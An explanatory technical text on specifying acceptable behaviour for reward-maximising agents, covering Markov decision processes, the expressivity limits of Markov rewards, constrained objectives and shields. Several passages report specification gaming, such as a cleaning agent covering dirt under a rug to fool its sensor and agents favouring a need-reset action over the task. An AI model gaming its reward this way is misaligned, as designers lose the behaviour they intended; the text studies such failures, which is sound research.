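# Specifying acceptable behaviour for reward-maximising agents: reward functions, explicit constraints and shields

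## What does it mean to specify behaviour for a reward-maximising agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward, but nobody shows it the right action. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers the method from small problems that fit in a table, through Atari games and Go, to the training of language models.

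A reward-maximising agent does whatever brings the most reward, so its designer must specify in advance, in a form a machine can use, which behaviour is acceptable. The designer can put everything into the reward and rely on the highest-scoring behaviour being the right one, or can state separately what the agent must or must not do. The same mathematical model can express both approaches precisely.

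### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. It consists of

- a set of states that the world can be in, one of them the start state;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has taken a particular action in a particular state;
- a reward function R, which attaches a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s;
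- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The two states are a high battery and a low battery. In both, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then a person has to rescue the robot. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

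The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Bista gives the example of a robot whose state is only its current camera image. The same image can occur at different speeds, so the same action can have different results, and the designer has to add speed to the state. The reward function also depends only on the current step, so if the designer cares about something that happened earlier, the state has to include a record of it.

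A decision process without its reward function is the environment. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the process first without rewards and then with them. This order makes sense because the designer chooses the reward, which Bista calls "part of the model, not a fact of nature", but mostly has to accept the environment.

### Policies, value and visit counts

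A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each situation it gives either one action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each available action (a stochastic policy). A policy may take the whole history into account, but Goodall and colleagues note that an agent that only has to maximise reward can do just as well using the current state alone.

An agent following a policy collects a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … The return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. For tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1.

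Chance affects the return, so the agent aims to maximise the expected (average) return from the start state, which is the value of its policy, J(π). A policy with a high value can still do badly in the short run. Bista describes a drone that provides wireless coverage and is hovering over a crowd of users with its battery nearly flat. Staying put earns the most reward now, but leaving to recharge may earn more in total.

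An optimal policy has the highest achievable value, J*. A policy is ε-optimal, or near-optimal, if it falls short of that by at most ε:

J* − J(π) ≤ ε.

The weaker notion matters in practice. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) points out that current deep-learning methods are not guaranteed to find the optimum, so a designer can write a correct reward function and still get the wrong behaviour. Because ε is in units of reward, doubling every reward also doubles every gap, and a given ε means little to someone who does not know the scale.

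There is another way to write the value, and much of the theory of what rewards can and cannot do rests on it. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. These are the policy's discounted visit counts. Every visit to the pair (s, a) at step t adds γᵗR(s, a) to the return. Group the steps of a run by the pair that occurred, take R(s, a) outside each group, average over runs, and what is left in each group is F(s, a). Hence

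J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write this as the inner product of the reward function and the visit counts. It works like a shopping bill, with the visit counts as quantities and the rewards as prices. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, and two policies with identical counts have identical values whatever the prices are.

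### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. Its only decision is which of two routes to take from the depot. If it has a collision on the short route, it still delivers the parcel, so the task reward is 10 either way. Each delivery ends after a step or two, and γ is 1.

| Choice at the depot | Task reward | Probability of a collision | Acceptable to the designer? |
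|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.05 | No |
| Long route | 8 | 0 | Yes |

Consider a policy that takes the short route with probability p. Its visit count for "short route" is p and for "long route" 1 − p. The collision itself is a state in which the only action is to carry on, and the visit count there is 0.05p. The rewards that go with these three counts are 10, 8 and 0, so the value is

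10p + 8(1 − p) + 0 × 0.05p = 8 + 2p.

This value grows with p, so the optimal policy takes the short route every time. Its value is 10, and it collides in one delivery out of twenty on average. Always taking the long route has a value of 8, so it is ε-optimal only if ε is at least 2. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, but the designer gave collisions a penalty of zero in the sum.

### What the designer wants and what the agent receives

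In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who maximises reward. Alice first has to settle what the task is, and then find a signal that will lead Bob to carry it out. Abel and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and reward as an answer only to the second. Alice may know every detail of the environment, but Bob has to learn about it by interacting with it, and what Alice knows reaches him only if it affects the signal.

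In the delivery example, Alice can easily answer her first question, since she knows she wants the long route. Abel and colleagues allow a task to take the form, among others, of a set of acceptable policies, which are those Alice would be content to see Bob follow. Here that set has one member. The second question is harder for her because the rewards of 10 and 8 lead Bob to the other route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) builds the same separation into its model, with a visible reward R that the agent observes and a hidden function R* that encodes the designer's true objective and is used to evaluate the agent. For the delivery robot, R* would rank the long route first.

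A reward signal can give nearly the same score to behaviour the designer wants and behaviour the designer does not want. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates this with a robot that should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin on a five-by-five grid. The robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, and dirt under a rug does not look dirty. Osei wrote one policy that covers the dirt and another that takes it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9, although the first policy binned nothing and the second binned an average of 3.6 pieces. Osei then trained a learning agent on the sensor signal, on a single fixed layout, and it ended up with a score of 23 and an empty bin. Osei created the gap between reward and intended behaviour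 on purpose, so the experiment does not show how common such gaps are.

Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the well-known advice that designers should use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so it should earn reward only for winning. This is good advice when the designer doesn't care about the means, but the delivery robot's designer does, because arriving without a collision is part of what she wants. The same chapter suggests that its can-collecting robot might also receive negative rewards for bumping into things.

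### Implicit and explicit specification

In an implicit specification, the designer writes only a reward function. Acceptable behaviour is then whatever that function ranks at or near the top, and it is never stated explicitly. The can-collecting robot is a typical case. Its reward function does not forbid running the battery flat, but penalises a rescue by as much as it rewards collecting three cans. Whether the robot should risk a rescue also depends on how many cans a search yields and how often the battery runs out. The designer therefore cannot determine the acceptable behaviour from the penalty alone, and has to solve the MDP or train an agent and watch what it does.

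Roy and colleagues, working with the video-game company Ubisoft, describe the resulting routine. An engineer decides what the behaviour should look like, writes a reward function whose optimal policy ought to produce it, trains an agent, checks the outcome, and usually has to repeat the process. This is commonly called reward engineering. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) contrasts it with stating the constraint directly, and warns that rewards fitted to one environment may have side effects or hide bugs.

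A reward function used as an implicit specification ranks policies by value but does not define the point on that scale at which behaviour becomes unacceptable. It also does not distinguish a forbidden outcome from one that only reduces the reward. Someone who inspected the delivery robot's rewards of 10 and 8 could not tell whether the designer had considered the collisions and accepted them or had never thought of them.

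An explicit specification is a separate statement of what is forbidden or required, which anyone can check without consulting the reward. Goodall and colleagues use a miniature Pac-Man game in which the goal is to "collect the food" and the safety property is to "avoid the ghost". They list a reward of 100 for the food and −1 otherwise. The ghost appears only in the safety property, and the problem is to find the best policy among those that satisfy that property. Such specifications need not be absolute. In one of Roy and colleagues' navigation tasks, the agent has to keep off forbidden terrain 99% of the time.

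An explicit specification leaves different things open. A robot that never left the depot would comply with a ban on collisions but deliver nothing, so the reward normally stays in place beside the rule. A rule about outcomes is also of little use to someone who does not know which actions lead to them. At the depot, "no collisions" rules out the short route only for someone who knows that collisions happen on that route. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the general point that, without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

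A designer can also specify the wrong behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, which checks that the definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Acceptable behaviour can be hard to define. In the report's example, some biology protocols are used in both harmless and harmful experiments, so a rule that mentions only the protocol will permit too much or forbid too much. *ROSARL* (2023) argues that a cost function for unsafe behaviour can be as hard to write as a reward function, so designers should aim for a better reward function instead of adding a separate cost function.

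The delivery robot's designer could repair her specification in several ways. She could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, which would keep the specification implicit. She could leave the task reward as it is and limit the expected number of collisions per delivery. This would give her a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one signal subject to limits on the expected totals of others. She could write a rule, perhaps in a formal logic, that no collision may ever happen. Or she could fit the robot with a shield, which checks each action against a safety specification before the robot carries it out and blocks or replaces any action that would break it.

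## Which sets of acceptable behaviour can a reward function express?

The delivery robot had only one acceptable route, and its designer could easily have made that route optimal by swapping the rewards of 10 and 8. For some other tasks, no suitable rewards exist. Whether they exist depends on how a task is defined.

### The reward hypothesis as a theorem

The most optimistic view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to be true.

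They derive preferences about policies from preferences about what happens. A transition t is one observation together with the action the agent takes, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences are between probability distributions over histories, here called A, B and C. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B draws a history from A with probability p and from B otherwise. One policy is at least as good as another if the distribution it produces over histories of length n is at least as good for every n from some point onwards.

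Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The person can compare any two distributions, though the verdict may be that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
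- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a p between 0 and 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences that satisfy these four conditions have a utility function u, and the distribution with the higher expected utility is always preferred. The reward at each step can then be defined as the amount by which the latest transition raised the utility of the history so far, but this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start. A reward function in an MDP is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step, and expressing the preferences with such a function requires a fifth condition.

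Write t·A for the distribution in which the transition t comes first and a history drawn from A follows. Temporal γ-indifference holds if each transition has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

This is easier to read in terms of utility, where it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B)).

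Putting the same transition in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their returns by γ(t). The difference can shrink or disappear, but the worse future cannot become the better one.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward function r and a discount function γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every transition t and history h, where the empty history has utility 0 and expected utility orders the distributions. The main step of the proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone, and apply the fifth condition with A as the history h and B as the empty history. The equation follows directly. Applying it again and again gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can differ from one transition to the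 next. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, adapt the fifth condition to the case of a single fixed discount factor.

The theorem also applies when the preferences belong to a designer who watches the process, perhaps seeing more of it than the agent does, and hands out the rewards. The strongest argument for implicit specification is therefore that if a designer's preferences about outcomes satisfy the five conditions, some reward function captures them completely.

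### Acceptable sets, read two ways

Abel and colleagues start with behaviour. Their designer, Alice, sorts the deterministic policies in a given environment into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She then needs a Markov reward function that separates the two groups. This requirement can be read in two ways.

- On the equal reading, all acceptable policies are optimal and no others are.
- On the range reading, there is an ε such that every acceptable policy is ε-optimal, and every unacceptable policy has a lower value than every acceptable one.

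Any reward function that meets the equal reading also meets the range reading, with ε = 0. Abel and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the environment, compare values from the start state, and do not consider how the agent learns.

If the agent has only one decision to make, a reward function can express any set of acceptable behaviour. At the depot, Alice can assign a reward of 1 to each acceptable route and 0 to the others. Abel and colleagues' two counterexamples each have two states and two actions.

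In one example, the agent starts in the first state and can never reach the second. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. The policy that takes action 2 in both states differs only in the state the agent never enters, so the two policies have identical visit counts and the same value under every reward function. Therefore, no reward function can make one acceptable and the other not.

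The other counterexample has the structure of the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR). Suppose the delivery robot now also drives back to the depot and can take North Street or South Street in each direction. The designer wants every round trip to cover both streets. The state is the robot's location, depot or customer, and either street takes it to the other location. The four deterministic policies, labelled by the street out and the street back, are NN, NS, SN and SS. Only NS and SN are acceptable.

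Let x and y be the discounted numbers of visits to the depot and to the customer. They are the same for every policy, because the robot alternates between the two places whatever it does. Then

J(NS) = x R(depot, N) + y R(customer, S)
J(SN) = x R(depot, S) + y R(customer, N).

Adding these two lines uses each of the four rewards once. Adding the values of NN and SS uses the same four rewards with the same weights, so

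J(NS) + J(SN) = J(NN) + J(SS).

Suppose the rewards make NS and SN both optimal, with value J*. Then the values of NN and SS add up to 2J*. Neither can exceed J*, so both equal J*, and these two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. The range reading doesn't help, because NS and SN can't both have higher values than NN and SS when the two pairs have the same total.

Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the XOR task, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. They also give a more natural inexpressible task, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

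The two readings give different results if the designer only wants the robot to use North Street at least once per round trip, so that SS is the only unacceptable policy. The equal reading fails, because if NN, NS and SN all have value J*, SS must too, by the sum above. On the range reading, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each drive along North Street and 0 for each drive along South Street. With γ = 0.9, the values of NN, NS, SN and SS are then 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, and any ε from about 5.3 up to just below 10 works. "Near-optimal" has a weak meaning here, since SN has less than half the maximum value and qualifies only because SS has even less.

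The general theorem is that some environments have acceptable sets that no Markov reward function can express, and the same is true of rankings of policies and trajectories. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate it informally as if every finite environment had such a set, but the robot with one decision is a counterexample.

### What the optimal policies of a reward have in common

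Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets work on the equal reading, if "optimal" means best from every state and not only from the start. A set works only if each state can be given its own list of permitted actions, so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only permitted actions. If it can, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal policies of any reward function form such a set, because the best actions in a state are the same for all optimal policies. In the round-trip example, accepting NS and SN means permitting both streets at both ends, which also lets in NN and SS.

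A reward function can therefore always single out one deterministic policy. Singling out exactly two is harder. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. A pair fits the description only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, and 324 pairs, or one in ten, meet that condition.

Randomised behaviour is even harder to express with a reward function. No Markov reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

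On the equal reading, then, a table of permitted actions can express any set of acceptable behaviour that a reward function can. The advantage of a reward function is that a designer can often write it without knowing the table. For example, someone who rewards an agent for reaching a goal doesn't need to know which way it should turn at each corner.

### Testing a given set

A designer can check whether a suitable reward function exists for a given environment and acceptable set. The environment determines each policy's visit counts, so the policy's value is linear in the unknown rewards. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues solve the resulting system by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

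The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so checking them all is impractical. Abel and colleagues instead check only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, only eight policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state. The algorithm for the equal reading is as follows.

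1. List the fringe.
2. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least a margin δ.
5. Search for the rewards with the largest δ. If δ is positive, return these rewards. Otherwise report that no reward function expresses the set.

Comparing acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. If such a path starts from an acceptable policy, it can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside would belong to the fringe and have a lower value. The set therefore contains an optimal policy. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimum passes through the fringe just before it enters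 the set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which makes it worse than every acceptable policy.

The same reasoning gives a quick test that can be done by hand. If a set is expressible, any policy in it can be turned into any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. The set containing only NS and SN fails this test because they differ in two places and the only policies between them, NN and SS, are outside the set.

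The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time stays manageable as the problem grows. This depends on rewards being able to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards must come from a small fixed set, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for rankings of policies is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

The algorithm requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who had both could simply program one of those policies into the agent, so the algorithm is more useful for studying what reward functions can express than for designing agents.

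Abel and colleagues used it this way on small random environments, most of them with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random acceptable sets, usually of two policies each, and counted how many were expressible. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible on the range reading than on the equal reading. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger, and fell most strikingly as their policies became more different, as one would expect if every mixture of acceptable policies must also be acceptable.

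Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases, though they warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. The share of real tasks that can be expressed could also be much higher, because designers' wishes are not random. For example, a rule such as "never take the short route" already has the form of a list of permitted actions.

Their second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function that the algorithm produced. It used a four-by-three grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Alice accepts two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, they choose a direction that can't lead into it and rely on slipping to make progress. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard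 algorithm that estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, it quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from Alice's policies on average. Neither result is surprising, because the designed reward was built from the policies Alice accepts and the usual reward favours less caution.

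### One reward for several environments

Designers often don't know exactly where an agent will operate. Abel and colleagues extend their algorithm to a list of possible environments by combining the inequalities from all of them. But they show that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward function works in all of them.

In their example, the agent moves at random from the start to one of two states, left or right. It should take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right one. In the first environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so an acceptable agent ends up in the left state and remains there. A reward of 1 for being on the left and −1 for being on the right expresses this. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so an acceptable agent ends up on the right and the rewards must be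 reversed.

This proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the designer can also reward actions, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 on the left and for action 2 on the right, which removes the difficulty in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions but do not construct one.

Skalse and Abate describe what they call modal tasks, in which it matters what the agent could do, and not only what it does. Their main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, but it has to avoid states from which it couldn't. In any one environment a reward function can express this, for instance by penalising those states, but which states they are depends on the environment's transitions. Skalse and Abate show that, for a modal task, no single Markov reward function ranks policies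 correctly in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transitions.

To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to know in advance which states the agent cannot come back from. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unmapped environments. The objection matters for safety because instructions about where a state can lead are useful when the designer's knowledge is imperfect. If an agent trains in a simulation that understates some dangers, telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more room for error than telling it to avoid only the unsafe states.

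### Ranking every policy

Most of Skalse and Abate's results require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, which is a stricter standard than expressing an acceptable set. They use this standard because a designer also needs the right ranking among the imperfect policies that training might produce.

Suppose the designer cares about several things, each with its own reward function, and has a rule for combining their values J₁, …, Jₖ into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward function reproduces this ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does. A Markov reward function therefore cannot express any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum with fixed weights.

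A simple example is a robot that visits one of two customers each day and should look after whichever is worse off. Always visiting the first customer gives the two customers values of 10 and 0, and always visiting the second gives them 0 and 10. Tossing a coin gives them 5 and 5, which the designer likes best. But under any single reward function, the coin-tossing policy's value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, the same problem affects strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another.

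Attitudes to risk are also difficult to express. A designer might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each additional unit counts for less. One might hope to do the same here and find a second reward function whose return is a concave function of the first one's return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

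G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b positive. The second return is just the first on a different scale, so it can't add any caution.

The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out that the result can fail if we consider only sequences that can occur. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the current state reveals the whole past. A Markov reward can therefore depend on the past as well, which lets the designer transform the return in any way she likes.

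### Using several rewards at once

If a single reward per step cannot express which policies are acceptable, a designer can use several. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each step a list of rewards and sets a minimum for the total of each reward. A policy is acceptable if it reaches every minimum, and it does not have to maximise any of the totals.

This solves the XOR task. In Miura's solution, translated to the round trip with γ = 0.9, each drive along South Street earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and North Street earns 0 on both. The minimum returns are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of drives along South Street must be between 2 and 8. This number is 0 for NN, 10 for SS, about 4.7 for NS and about 5.3 for SN, so only NS and SN, the two acceptable policies, meet both minimums.

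Miura also gives a geometric explanation, in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function with a minimum accepts every point on one side of a flat surface. One surface can separate the acceptable points from the unacceptable ones exactly when no weighted average of acceptable points equals a weighted average of unacceptable points. In the XOR task, the midpoint between NS and SN is also the midpoint between NN and SS, so one surface can't work. Several surfaces can work together as long as no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable ones, and the designer needs at most one surface per unacceptable policy.

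A deterministic policy's visit counts are always at a corner of the space of possible visit counts, so they can't be an average of other visit counts. Miura concludes that several rewards, each with a minimum, can express any set of deterministic policies unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same visit counts, as in the example with the unreachable state.

The guarantee no longer holds for randomised policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at each end of its trip to choose a street. It drives the same street twice on half of its round trips, so the designer rejects it. Its visit counts are exactly the average of those of NS and SN, so by Miura's condition no number of rewards and minimums can exclude this robot while accepting NS and SN. The visit counts show how often the robot uses each street from each end, but not whether its two choices on a trip differ.

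### Which assumption fails, and what memory repairs

The counterexamples are consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, who identify where each one departs from the theorem's conditions.

In the example with the unreachable state, Alice prefers one policy to another although both lead to the same histories. Bowling and colleagues rule out such a preference by assuming that preferences about policies depend only on the histories they produce. Their assumption is reasonable if the environment is as described. But a designer who isn't sure that the second state is unreachable has a good reason to care what the agent would do there.

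The XOR task violates the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, adding the same transition before two futures can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. The designer's preference between the two return routes does reverse, depending on the route out. She would rather have the robot return along South Street if it drove out along North Street, and along North Street if it drove out along South Street.

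A reward function can express this task if the state at the customer also records which street the robot arrived by. The robot then gets a reward of 1 for returning along the other street. This also rules out the coin-tossing robot, which earns only half as much as the acceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues note that the record can be a small finite-state machine, which the designer can maintain herself and use to assign the rewards.

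If the state contains the entire history, which is possible in principle, the fifth condition is unnecessary and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough for a reward function to exist. Abel and colleagues chose not to study such rewards because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes these rewards a doubtful target for learning. The practical question is therefore how little of the past the state needs to contain. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences that depend on the full history, gives conditions under which they can still be evaluated step by step, and uses the result to reduce the history to a smaller state. Memory also helps with attitudes to risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state a quantity called the stock, which carries information about past rewards.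 Abel and Ho note that this lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

Memory does not help when preferences violate one of the first four conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a designer who considers any chance of a particular unsafe outcome worse than every safe alternative. These preferences violate continuity. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a collision, and a fast delivery is better than a slow one. Continuity requires some gamble between a fast delivery and a collision to be exactly as good as a slow delivery. No such gamble exists for this designer, because the gamble is worse than the slow delivery if there is any chance of a collision and better if there is none.

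Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences need two numbers, the chance of staying safe and the ordinary reward, with the reward used only to break ties. Constrained objectives do not fit the theorem either, because they can violate both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show.

Independence also matters for the rock-paper-scissors problem. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for being unpredictable, and their best policies are randomised, which conflicts with the usual conditions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising, and the bonus then follows from the conditions instead of violating them.

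Abel and Ho list constrained, lexicographic and temporal-logic goals among those that a Markov reward cannot express. They add that expressive power had little to do with why Markov rewards became standard. These rewards work well with dynamic programming, which many planning and learning algorithms use to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

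## Is a near-optimal agent an acceptable one?

On the range reading of an acceptable set, the designer may choose whichever ε separates acceptable policies from the rest. She cannot choose how far a trained agent's policy falls short of the optimum, which depends on the learning algorithm, the training time and luck. Even if the reward function ranks all policies correctly, a designer who knows only that the agent's value is within ε of the maximum has in effect accepted every ε-optimal policy.

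Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds a penalty of 50 for each collision. The short route is now worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 and the long route is still worth 8, so the optimal policy takes the long route, as she wants. A policy that takes the short route with probability p has a value of 8 − 0.5p. If ε is 0.5 or more, the ε-optimal set includes the policy that always takes the short route, and the robot then collides on one delivery in twenty, as it did before the penalty. If ε is 0.1, the robot may still take the short route on up to one delivery in five, and only ε = 0 rules that route out completely.

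Shortfalls can be much larger than this. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a small grid to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs at once. An agent that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75 per episode, all of it from relieving needs, whereas some route to the goal earned at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. With the reset action available, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Every failed episode fell short of the achievable reward by about 0.7 or more. Solving the task earned more reward, but the learner stayed close to random behaviour. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each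 use of the reset action was enough to get the task solved in every run.

### How often can a near-optimal policy break a rule?

If the reward contains a penalty for breaking a rule, near-optimality does limit how often the agent breaks it. Suppose the agent pays a penalty c at most once per run, without discounting. Let T(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, leaving out the penalty, and V(π) the probability that it breaks the rule. Its value is then

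J(π) = T(π) − cV(π).

Let T_max be the best task return of any policy, and T_safe the task return of some policy that never breaks the rule. That policy pays no penalty, so the optimal value J* is at least T_safe. If π is ε-optimal, then

T(π) − cV(π) ≥ J* − ε ≥ T_safe − ε.

Since T(π) is at most T_max, rearranging gives

V(π) ≤ (T_max − T_safe + ε) / c.

For the delivery robot with ε = 0.5, the bound is (10 − 8 + 0.5)/50 = 0.05. A robot that always takes the short route collides with exactly this probability, so no smaller bound could hold in general.

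The numerator is the most that breaking the rule can gain plus the training error ε. A designer who wants at most one collision per hundred deliveries, and expects a shortfall of up to 0.5, can set c to 2.5/0.01 = 250. This is cautious, because with that penalty the short route is worth −2.5 and the worst 0.5-optimal robot collides only about once in 420 deliveries. But she has to know how large ε is, and a larger penalty helps less if it also makes the task harder to learn. If ε grows in proportion to c, the bound never falls below ε/c.

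With discounting, V becomes a count in which later collisions carry less weight. For γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 counts as about 0.005 of a collision at the start, so the bound hardly restricts what the agent does late in a run.

The size of a shortfall is also a poor guide to how bad the result is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work usually measures performance against the optimum, which cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what the designer would get without deploying any agent, and anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly a world without the improvements people have made. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far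 it has fallen from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase, for example, ends up only slightly below the baseline.

On this view, the designer should compare ε with J* minus the baseline. If not delivering is worth 0, both of the robot's routes are better than having no robot, and a 0.5-optimal robot is still useful. A tolerance above 8 would accept robots that are worse than having no robot.

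An agent with a good total can also behave terribly at some moment. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves this for a problem in adaptive control, where a controller has to steer a system with unknown parameters. Success there is usually measured by regret, the total cost minus the cost of a benchmark given full information in advance. Regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the system's largest deviation is unbounded. Conversely, the controller with the smallest worst-case deviation can have regret that grows in proportion to time. A designer can therefore infer little about the worst moment from a near-optimal total.

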